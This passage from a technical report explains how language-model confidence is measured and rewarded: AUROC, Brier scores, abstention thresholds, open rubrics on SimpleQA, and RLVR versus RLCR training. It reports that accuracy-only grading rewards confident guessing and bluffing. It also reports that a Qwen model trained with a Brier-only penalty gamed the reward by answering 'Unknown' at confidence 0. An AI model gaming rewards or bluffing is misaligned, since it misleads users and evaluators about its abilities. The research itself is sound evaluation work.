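Another option is to compare discrimination instead of calibration, usually with AUROC. The older model in the running example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and the two answers are tied in 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81.

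The newer model has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 600 pairs and ties in 1,300, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. The newer model's confidence is therefore only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while the older model's was fairly informative.

Resolution shows the same decline, but we have to adjust it before comparing models. Its maximum is the uncertainty term, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%, so a very accurate model can't have high resolution. Dividing resolution by the uncertainty term gives the proportion, from 0 to 1, by which the model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answers are right.

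| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Resolution / uncertainty term, Brier score | 0.375 | 0.048 |
| Resolution / uncertainty term, log score | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Brier skill score | 0.375 | −0.22 |

The skill score in the last row normalizes the whole Brier score by comparing it with that of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) recommends this kind of normalization because an unskilled forecaster can get a very low Brier score when most outcomes are the same. The newer model's skill is negative because its stated confidence scores worse than that constant forecast. But the skill score includes the calibration term, which normalized resolution leaves out, so accuracy affects the skill score in the same way it affects ECE.

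AUROC has other limitations besides not measuring calibration. It doesn't reflect how many errors a model makes, so models with error rates of 5% and 40% can have the same AUROC. It gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers, while someone with time to check only ten answers cares only about how the least confident answers are ranked. It also depends on how finely a model states its confidence, since rounding creates ties. In LifeEval, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models, so some of the difference in AUROC between a chat model and a reasoning model could come from rounding.

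### Which questions remain hard

AUROC isn't fully independent of accuracy either. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) points out that each model's right and wrong answers create a separate classification problem. This problem may be harder for one model than for another, so the paper concludes that evaluators can't directly compare these AUROCs. It accepts the comparison when all models face the same labels, as in a test of whether an image comes from a different dataset.

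In the running example, 35 of the older model's 40 wrong answers have a confidence of 0.3. Suppose an update corrects 30 of these, raises their confidence to 0.9, and changes nothing else. The updated model is better on 30 questions and identical on the other 70.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.126 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.67 |
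| Resolution / uncertainty term | 0.375 | 0.063 |

AUROC and normalized resolution fall sharply because the update removed the errors that were easiest to detect. The five errors at confidence 0.9 remain, and they are now five of ten errors instead of five of 40. ECE also gets worse, because most of the answers at confidence 0.3 are now right.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) objects that AUROC can reward developers for making a model less accurate. The same table, read in reverse, gives an example, since getting 30 more questions wrong with low confidence would raise the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.81. The paper recommends the area under the risk–coverage curve instead, which tracks the error rate among the remaining answers as the evaluator discards the least confident ones. This area depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks the answers, so it would favour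 the updated model but can't show whether discrimination alone has changed.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) defends AUROC with evidence from 523 image classifiers. AUROC's rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. The paper argues that the perverse effect is likely only in artificial models. A correlation near zero is good evidence that AUROC doesn't systematically favour more or less accurate classifiers. It is weaker evidence about any single pair of models, and a new version of a language model may well correct the answers that the old one was unsure about.

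A fall in AUROC between two versions could therefore mean that the model has become worse at recognizing its errors, or that only the hard-to-recognize errors are left. Comparing the versions only on questions that both got right or both got wrong can help distinguish these explanations. The same questions then count as right and wrong for both versions, which addresses the objection from Ashukha and colleagues, but the comparison omits questions that only one version got right.

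In the paired counts used earlier, the older and newer models got the same 55 questions right and the same 25 wrong. The older model had only five wrong answers at confidence 0.9, so its average confidence on the 25 shared errors is at most 0.42. Its average on the 55 shared right answers is at least 0.73. The newer model's confidence is always between 0.85 and 0.95, so its two averages differ by at most 0.10. Because the newer model gave high confidence to the same 25 errors, most of which had low confidence from the older model, the fall in AUROC from 0.81 to 0.60 isn't just a result of losing errors that were easier to detect.

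## When a model should decline to answer, and how grading changes that

A model can answer when its confidence is high and decline when it is low. The right cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. An accuracy ranking scores the two the same, which rewards models for answering everything.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

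p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive if p × (1 + L) is greater than L. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds:

t = L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the penalty L is 1 and the cut-off is 0.5. Raising L to 3 moves the cut-off to 0.75, and raising it to 9 moves it to 0.9. Conversely, someone who wants a model to answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right is treating one wrong answer as being as bad as 99 right answers are good.

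The idea is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in automatic recognition. Some school and university entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the same study lists India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT. On a test with five options per question, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer gives a cut-off of 0.2, so a blind guess gains nothing on average.

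Under plain accuracy, L and the cut-off are both 0. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, and declining always scores zero.

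Under this rule, the older and newer models each answer a question only if their stated confidence is above the cut-off. The last column shows the newer model after recalibration, which lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 and from 0.85 to 0.50. Scores are points over the 100 questions.

| Penalty L | Cut-off t | Older model | Newer model, as stated | Newer model, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
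| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 30 | −20 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | −120 | 0 |

With no penalty, both models answer everything and the score is the number of right answers. When each wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), the older model declines the 50 questions on which its confidence is 0.3. It gets 45 of the other 50 right and five wrong, for 40 points. The newer model still answers everything and gets 70 right and 30 wrong, also for 40 points.

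At L = 3, the older model answers the same 50 questions and scores 45 − 15 = 30. The newer model's confidence is never below 0.85, so it again answers every question and scores 70 − 90 = −20. The newer model scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller than the credit for a right one, and the older model scores higher at larger penalties, up to L = 19, where both models decline every question.

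### Wrong cut-offs and wrong questions

Recalibration recovers 20 of the 50 points by which the newer model trails at L = 3, because the model then declines the 20 questions that it answers correctly only half the time. Its other 80 answers are right 75% of the time, exactly at the cut-off, so they add nothing to its score on average, and the recalibrated model can't score above 0. Recalibration can't recover the other 30 points because the model's confidence doesn't identify a group of answers that are right more than 75% of the time.

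Two models from earlier in the report each have one fault without the other. Both get 70 of 100 questions right. One gives a confidence of 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one, so it discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated. At L = 3, both values are above the cut-off of 0.75, so it answers every question and scores −20. Moving its cut-off to 0.985 would raise its score to 70, the maximum for a model with 70 right answers.

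The other model's confidence is 0.7 on every question, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. It declines every question and earns 0, which is the best it can do at this penalty. It would have got 70 of those questions right, but no cut-off can separate them from the 30 it would have got wrong.

Miscalibration therefore puts the cut-off in the wrong place, and an evaluator with past results can correct it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that can give up partway through their reasoning. A cut-off on the estimated chance of success matches the intended cut-off on the true chance only if the estimate is well calibrated. Poor discrimination makes the model decline the wrong questions. When the newer model drops its 20 least confident answers, it loses 10 right answers and avoids 10 errors. The older model drops its 50 least confident answers,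 losing 15 right answers and avoiding 35 errors.

Abstaining can be worth more than extra accuracy. If the older model answered all 100 questions at L = 3, it would score 60 − 120 = −60 instead of 30. Gans (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, using an economic model of a tool whose reliability varies from task to task. A user who sees only the tool's average quality may be right to reject it, but a user who can see where it is unreliable can skip those tasks and benefit from the rest.

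### Risk–coverage curves

A *risk–coverage curve* shows the results of every possible cut-off, so it doesn't need a value for L as the threshold rule does. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and keeps a growing share of them. The curve plots the error rate among the kept answers (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). Answers with equal confidence are added in random order, so the figures below are averages over those orders.

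| Coverage | Risk, older model | Risk, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 67% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 32.5% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 30% |

The curves cross at a coverage of two-thirds. The older model makes fewer errors for a user who needs answers to less than two-thirds of the questions, but the newer model is better for anyone who needs more. An accuracy ranking compares the models only at full coverage, the right-hand end of the curves.

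The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. It is 0.192 for the older model and 0.255 for the newer one. The area depends on the confidence numbers only through their order, so recalibration that keeps the order doesn't change it. But accuracy affects it strongly. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is a flat line at the overall error rate, and the area is 1 − a for accuracy a. If every right answer is ranked above every wrong one, the risk stays at zero until coverage reaches a, and the area is (1 − a) + a ln a.

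| Model | Accuracy | Area | Area with no discrimination | Area with perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60% | 0.192 | 0.400 | 0.094 |
| Newer | 70% | 0.255 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| Same confidence on every answer | 90% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.005 |

The model in the last row has the best area of the three, even though its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to trust. An evaluator can isolate discrimination by calculating where the area falls between its value with no discrimination (0%) and its value with perfect discrimination (100%). The older model scores 68%, the newer one 18%, and the last one 0%.

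*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is 1 minus the area under the risk–coverage curve. It tests models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. The area was 0.533 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.049 for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of this gap probably comes from accuracy, although the paper describes the area as a measure of how well confidence ranks the answers. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, which is likely on such hard questions, their average confidence and ECE imply accuracies of about 39% and 7%.

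### From thresholds to the Brier score

The Brier score also summarizes decisions to answer or decline, averaged over every possible cut-off. The proof is easiest on a different scale, where a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and declining scores t. The expected score for answering is p, so the model should again answer only if p is above t. For any fixed t, subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, in which a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L.

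If a model has confidence c in an answer, it gives that answer at every threshold t below c and declines at every t above c. We can compare its score with that of someone who knows whether the answer is right and always makes the better choice.

- If the answer is right, the better choice is always to give it. The model falls short only when t is above c, where it scores t instead of 1 and loses 1 − t. Plotted against t, this loss forms a triangle that falls from a height of 1 − c to zero, over a base of 1 − c. Its area is (1 − c)² / 2.
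- If the answer is wrong, the better choice is always to decline. The model falls short only when t is below c, where it scores 0 instead of t and loses t. This triangle has a height and a base of c, so its area is c² / 2.

Since t runs from 0 to 1, each area is the average loss over all cut-offs. The squared difference between confidence and outcome is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so the average loss is exactly half of it in both cases. Averaging over all the answers gives:

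Average shortfall = Brier score / 2

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues and its reading in terms of decisions to Schervish in 1989. (Their own statement of the theorem omits the factor of one half, which their cost scale requires. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) includes it.)

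For the older model, the shortfall is 0.150 / 2 = 0.075 per question, and for the newer one it is 0.2565 / 2 = 0.128. But the newer model also has a higher ceiling, because perfect decisions are worth more when more answers are right. With perfect decisions, each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores t, which averages 0.5, so the ceiling is (1 + a) / 2. The average score is therefore:

Average score = (1 + a − Brier score) / 2

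This comes to 72.5 points over 100 questions for the older model and 72.2 for the newer one. The newer model gains five points from its higher accuracy but loses 5.3 from its worse Brier score. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive the same combination of accuracy and Brier score as a training reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*.

Weighting some cut-offs more than others produces other proper scores. Weighting each t by 1 / (t(1 − t)) makes the average shortfall equal the log score. This weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, which is why the log score is infinite for a wrong answer with confidence 1, an answer the model would give however large the penalty. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states the converse, that every sufficiently regular proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted average of this kind. Choosing a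 proper score therefore means choosing how much weight to give each penalty.

A test with only one penalty is less informative. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that a score at a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasts on the same side of the threshold get the same score. At L = 3, for example, stated confidences of 0.76 and 0.99 in an answer lead to the same decision and the same score.

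### Grading on the main leaderboards

Few benchmarks penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten evaluations from four mid-2025 leaderboards (HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and HLE), and nine of them give no credit for declining to answer. These nine include multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which have no "I don't know" option, and mathematics tests that compare the final result with a reference.

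The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a confident falsehood. Kalai and colleagues also point out that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, wrong solutions as correct, which rewards bluffing even more.

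Ten evaluations are a small sample, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, but a larger survey of machine learning research found a similar pattern. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, appearing in over half the papers, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used the log score.

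Specialized tests of hallucination exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more will change little. Developers choose data, training methods and models by their scores on the main benchmarks, so a technique that makes a model decline more often looks like a step backwards. They therefore want the main benchmarks themselves to change. (Their paper also has a theorem on why errors arise in pretraining, which is a separate argument.)

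### Stating the penalty in the question

If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model can't know how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question. An open rubric might give full credit for a right answer, none for a wrong one, and 75% for "I don't know". For a test of plain accuracy, it would state that only right answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

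Even telling models that only right answers count can reverse their ranking. On the usual version of SimpleQA, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini. When the question included this rule, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

| Model | Rule stated | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
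| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more often. With the answers from the usual version, any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer is enough to put GPT-5-mini first.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen sensibly which questions to decline. When told to guess, it attempted another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its answers to the questions it had already attempted stayed about the same, it got roughly 9% of the extra ones right, compared with 43% of the original ones.

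In a larger experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a simple hallucination fix look worthwhile. The model answers each question twice, then checks whether its answers agree. If they do, it returns the first, and otherwise it declines. They tried this check on four leading models using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table shows scores per 100 questions without and with the check. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1.

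| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the question didn't include the rule, the check removed many errors but lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, and its accuracy fell by ten points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the fix. When the question included the rule, the check improved all four models at all four penalties.

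The result at L = 0 is less impressive than it looks, because the check there had the model pick the better of its two replies. Declining can't help when errors aren't penalized. The check also takes three calls to the model where an ordinary answer takes one, and Kalai and colleagues did not adjust for the extra calls.

The scores without the check are more informative about rankings. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than Grok 4 on the usual questions but only three points less accurate when the question included an instruction to guess, so most of the gap came from caution. On net score, Opus 4.5 ranked second of the four models when the question didn't state the penalty and last when it did. Its default caution helped when the penalty was unstated, but Grok 4 adjusted more when the question stated it, rising from 2 to 22 points while Opus 4.5 rose from 7 to 14.

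At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. At L = 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although it was clear from the question that guessing was worthwhile only with a better than 75% chance of being right.

High penalties also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. If 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, a faultless model loses only three points of accuracy, but at L = 9 it would score 97 − 27 = 70. SimpleQA Verified is a better basis for such tests. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* describes it as a 1,000-question version that addresses wrong labels, biased topics and repeated questions.

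### Who sets the penalty?

One objection is that any value of L is arbitrary. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for a lift's maximum load could kill someone. Benchmark designers can't know which kind of question a model will be used for, yet their choice of L can decide which model ranks first. In the running example, the newer model ranks first at L = 0 and the older one at L = 3.

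OpenAI's preprint replies that an arbitrary penalty is still fair if it appears in the question. A single model can then be best at every penalty by adjusting its cut-off. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that abstains often will score higher under some values of L and lower under others than a model that rarely abstains, so the choice of L determines which ranks higher. Stating the penalty answers the charge of unfairness, but the designers of a single-column leaderboard still have to decide how to combine the results for different penalties.

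Averaging over all cut-offs avoids choosing one, but it includes values that nobody would use. Medical statisticians have criticized the Brier score for this, because doctors deciding whether to order a biopsy care only about a narrow range of risks. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range. The two models were practically tied over the full range from 0 to 1, but suppose their users would want cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.9, which means penalties between 1 and 9. On the scale where declining scores t, the older model averages 80.0 points over that range and the newer one 70.9. A model that declined every question would get 70.0, so the newer model's answers gain these users only 0.9 points.

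Choosing the range is still a judgment, but people can debate it openly, and a leaderboard can publish results for several ranges. People who rank models by accuracy make the same kind of judgment implicitly, because accuracy sets the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. In most uses, a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, so zero is one of the harder values to defend.

Another objection is that real users rarely state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues accept this and still see a use for tests with unstated penalties, which could measure whether a model can tell from context how serious an error would be. They also accept that right, wrong and declined are crude categories. None of the three accurately describes a reply such as "probably 1987, but check", which is useful to many people.

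### Following a rule and knowing one's limits

To score well under an open rubric, a model must estimate its chance of being right, work out the cut-off, and answer or abstain accordingly. A low score could therefore mean that the model's estimates are poor, or that they are good but it fails to follow the instruction. A high score might show only that the model has learned to answer "I don't know" more often when a prompt mentions a large penalty.

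Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities by asking models for their confidence as well as their decision. They put penalties of up to 100 in the prompts for three question sets (HLE, GPQA Diamond and the much easier GSM8K). The penalty barely changed how often the models declined or how confident they said they were. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding also made little difference.

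Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' own decisions about when to answer with the threshold rule, applied to their stated confidence. This improved all ten models' scores on HLE with penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models' own decisions hadn't reflected. But all ten scores were still negative, so the models would have scored higher by never answering. Their ECEs ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, and with confidence this overstated, many wrong answers exceed even a high threshold.

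These results partly conflict with those of Kalai and colleagues, whose four models declined more often as the threshold rose in all cases but one. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, and any of these could explain the difference. In both studies, models answered far too often when the penalty was high.

Models seem to use some form of confidence when they decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested four models using their stated confidence and a separate calibrated measure. Each measure predicted which questions a model would decline, even after accounting for the other. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Models may have a habitual confidence cut-off that they fail to move when the stakes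 change, which would fit both this result and that of Wang and colleagues.

An evaluator can score each model twice, once on its own decisions about whether to answer and once on decisions that a program makes from its stated confidence. If the program does much better, the model's decisions don't make good use of that confidence. If both scores are poor, the stated confidence is the problem, and the calibration term and resolution show whether recalibration would help. The second score doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions about penalties, although the model still has to report its confidence when asked.

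Letting a program apply the cut-off may also be easier for developers. When Wu and colleagues trained a small model on questions that stated a random threshold, it declined more often overall but hardly responded to the threshold, and it declined too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They had more success training the model to state its confidence and applying the cut-off afterwards. But models can learn to follow a stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a training method that gives fine control over the threshold, with no outside program and little loss of general ability.

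## How training moves accuracy and confidence apart

In *pretraining*, developers teach a language model to predict text from a very large collection. In *post-training*, they usually fine-tune the model on example replies, adjust it towards replies that people prefer and, for reasoning models, reward it for right answers. These stages optimize different things, and some take no account of confidence.

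### Pretraining and the log score

Pretraining lowers the model's average log score on the next token. That score is strictly proper, so training pushes token probabilities towards calibration. It also rewards resolution and knowledge, because a model that assigns "Paris" a higher probability when it comes next gets a lower score than one that always assigns the word its overall frequency. At this stage, a single objective rewards accuracy, calibration and discrimination.

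The 2025 preprint from OpenAI has a short argument that the same pressure applies to whole texts. Pick a threshold and call a text "likely" if the model gives it a higher probability than that. Suppose likely texts make up a share q of what the model writes and a share r of real text. Now multiply the probability of every likely text by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The average log score changes by:

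ln(1 − q + qs) − r ln s

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is q − r. If likely texts make up 50% of the model's output but only 40% of real text, a factor slightly below 1 improves the score. If training can no longer improve the model in this way, q must equal r. This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns one threshold, while ECE covers every level of confidence.

### Why a calibrated base model produces falsehoods

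A base model, which has had only pretraining, is calibrated to how often a text occurs, not to how likely it is to be true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applies this idea to statements. If a model generates each statement in a group with a probability of one in a million, then the statements in that group should each make up, on average, about one in a million of the statements in real text.

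Their argument concerns arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays or what someone had for lunch.

1. New text will contain some true facts that the training data lacked. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of how many. If 20% of birthday statements appear once, about 20% of those in new text will be unfamiliar.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements that it has never seen.
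3. Nothing in the training data shows which of these are true. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

The result is a lower bound:

Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

Here the hallucination rate is the share of generated statements that are false. The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false statements increasingly outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala prove that the bound holds with 99% probability, assuming that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. The bound doesn't imply that a model must generate falsehoods about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known articles, or about arithmetic, which follows rules.

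OpenAI's preprint extends the bound to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". It also shows that a model that isn't calibrated over texts can avoid the bound. For example, a system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but its output looks nothing like real text.

The bound limits how accurate a base model's output can be, but it doesn't prevent the model from judging well how likely that output is to be right. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random will almost certainly be wrong, but it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave its guess a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it also gave Einstein's birthday with confidence near 1, its discrimination would be excellent. Kalai and Vempala point to research on detecting a model's falsehoods from its token probabilities, its internal workings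 or its replies to further questions. They consider this consistent with their theorem, since even an ideal text predictor would hallucinate.

### Before and after post-training

Early measurements suggested that calibration improved as models grew and worsened with post-training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the 2022 work of Kadavath and colleagues as showing that, with the right prompt, larger models give better-calibrated probabilities of being correct. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included two calibration plots, which Kalai and Vempala reprint. They compare the model's probabilities for options A to D on a multiple-choice exam with how often those options were right. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but calibration was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a trade-off for fewer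 hallucinations, though they note that their theorem covers a different kind of calibration from the one measured on the exam.

The plots show one model's token probabilities on one exam, and they concern calibration only, so discrimination may not have changed.

Later work looked more at stated confidence, with less consistent results. A 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), found that models trained on human feedback state confidence that is better calibrated than their token probabilities. Kim and Kang found the reverse in the five open models they tested. A base model's stated confidence can also be very poorly calibrated. The base model tested in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Qwen2.5-7B, had an ECE of 0.53 on questions that required combining several facts. The common summary that pretraining calibrates models and post-training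 worsens their calibration therefore applies, at best, to token probabilities.

### Rewards for right answers only

The standard way to train reasoning models is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence c, then:

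Expected reward = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average whether the model states a confidence of 0.10 or 0.99. The reward therefore doesn't push the stated confidence up or down. Declining to answer earns 0, as it does on an accuracy leaderboard. Confidence can still drift during training because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence.

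### Adding a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that confidence matters. Their method is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

Reward = z − (c − z)²

The first part is the usual reward and the second is the Brier score of that answer. The expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so:

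Expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the model does best by stating c = p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In theory, then, the penalty does not reduce accuracy.

This depends on the balance between the two parts. Under a Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating confidence 0. For a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right, the table compares an honest attempt with a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0.

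| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | 0 |
| RLCR | 0.09 | 0 |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | −0.12 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong with a log-score penalty | −0.31 | 0 |

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models do exploit such rewards. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with only a Brier or log-score penalty, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. With a doubled Brier penalty, a deliberate error gets a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. This penalty hardly affected accuracy on one mathematics dataset but destroyed it on another. On a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs,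 accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under right-or-wrong training. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with confidence 0. With RLCR's own weighting, accuracy stayed close to that of right-or-wrong training.

A model could still learn hard questions more slowly under RLCR than under RLVR, because raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward under RLCR, compared with 0.10 under RLVR.

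### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each question, so some could not be answered from the text. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. With RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence.

| Training and test questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
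|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | Base | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, tested on three mathematics sets | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
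| | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

RLVR, which rewards answers only for being right, raised the model's accuracy on HotpotQA by 23 points, but afterward its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were right. AUROC was 0.50, and the ECE and the Brier score both equaled the share of wrong answers, exactly as they would for a model that states confidence 1 on every answer.

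The ECE on HotpotQA nevertheless improved, from 0.53 to 0.37, because more of the overconfident answers were now right. On the six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and the ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46. Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their figures support this only for questions unlike those in training. Discrimination fell in both cases, though it was already low.

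Murphy's identity separates RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA into calibration and resolution. For the RLVR model, the calibration term is about 0.37² = 0.137, resolution is zero and the uncertainty term is 0.233. The RLCR model has almost the same uncertainty term, 0.235, and a Brier score of 0.21. If its calibration term is close to zero, as its ECE of 0.03 suggests, its resolution is about 0.025, roughly a tenth of the maximum. Most of the gain is therefore in calibration, and the model still can't identify most of its errors.

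The reward affects calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty does. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA without that analysis, while adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to judge the RLVR model's answers. It had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA, so the answers and reasoning contained clues to correctness that the model's stated confidence did not reflect. On the six other datasets, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR.

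### Successors and a failed attempt

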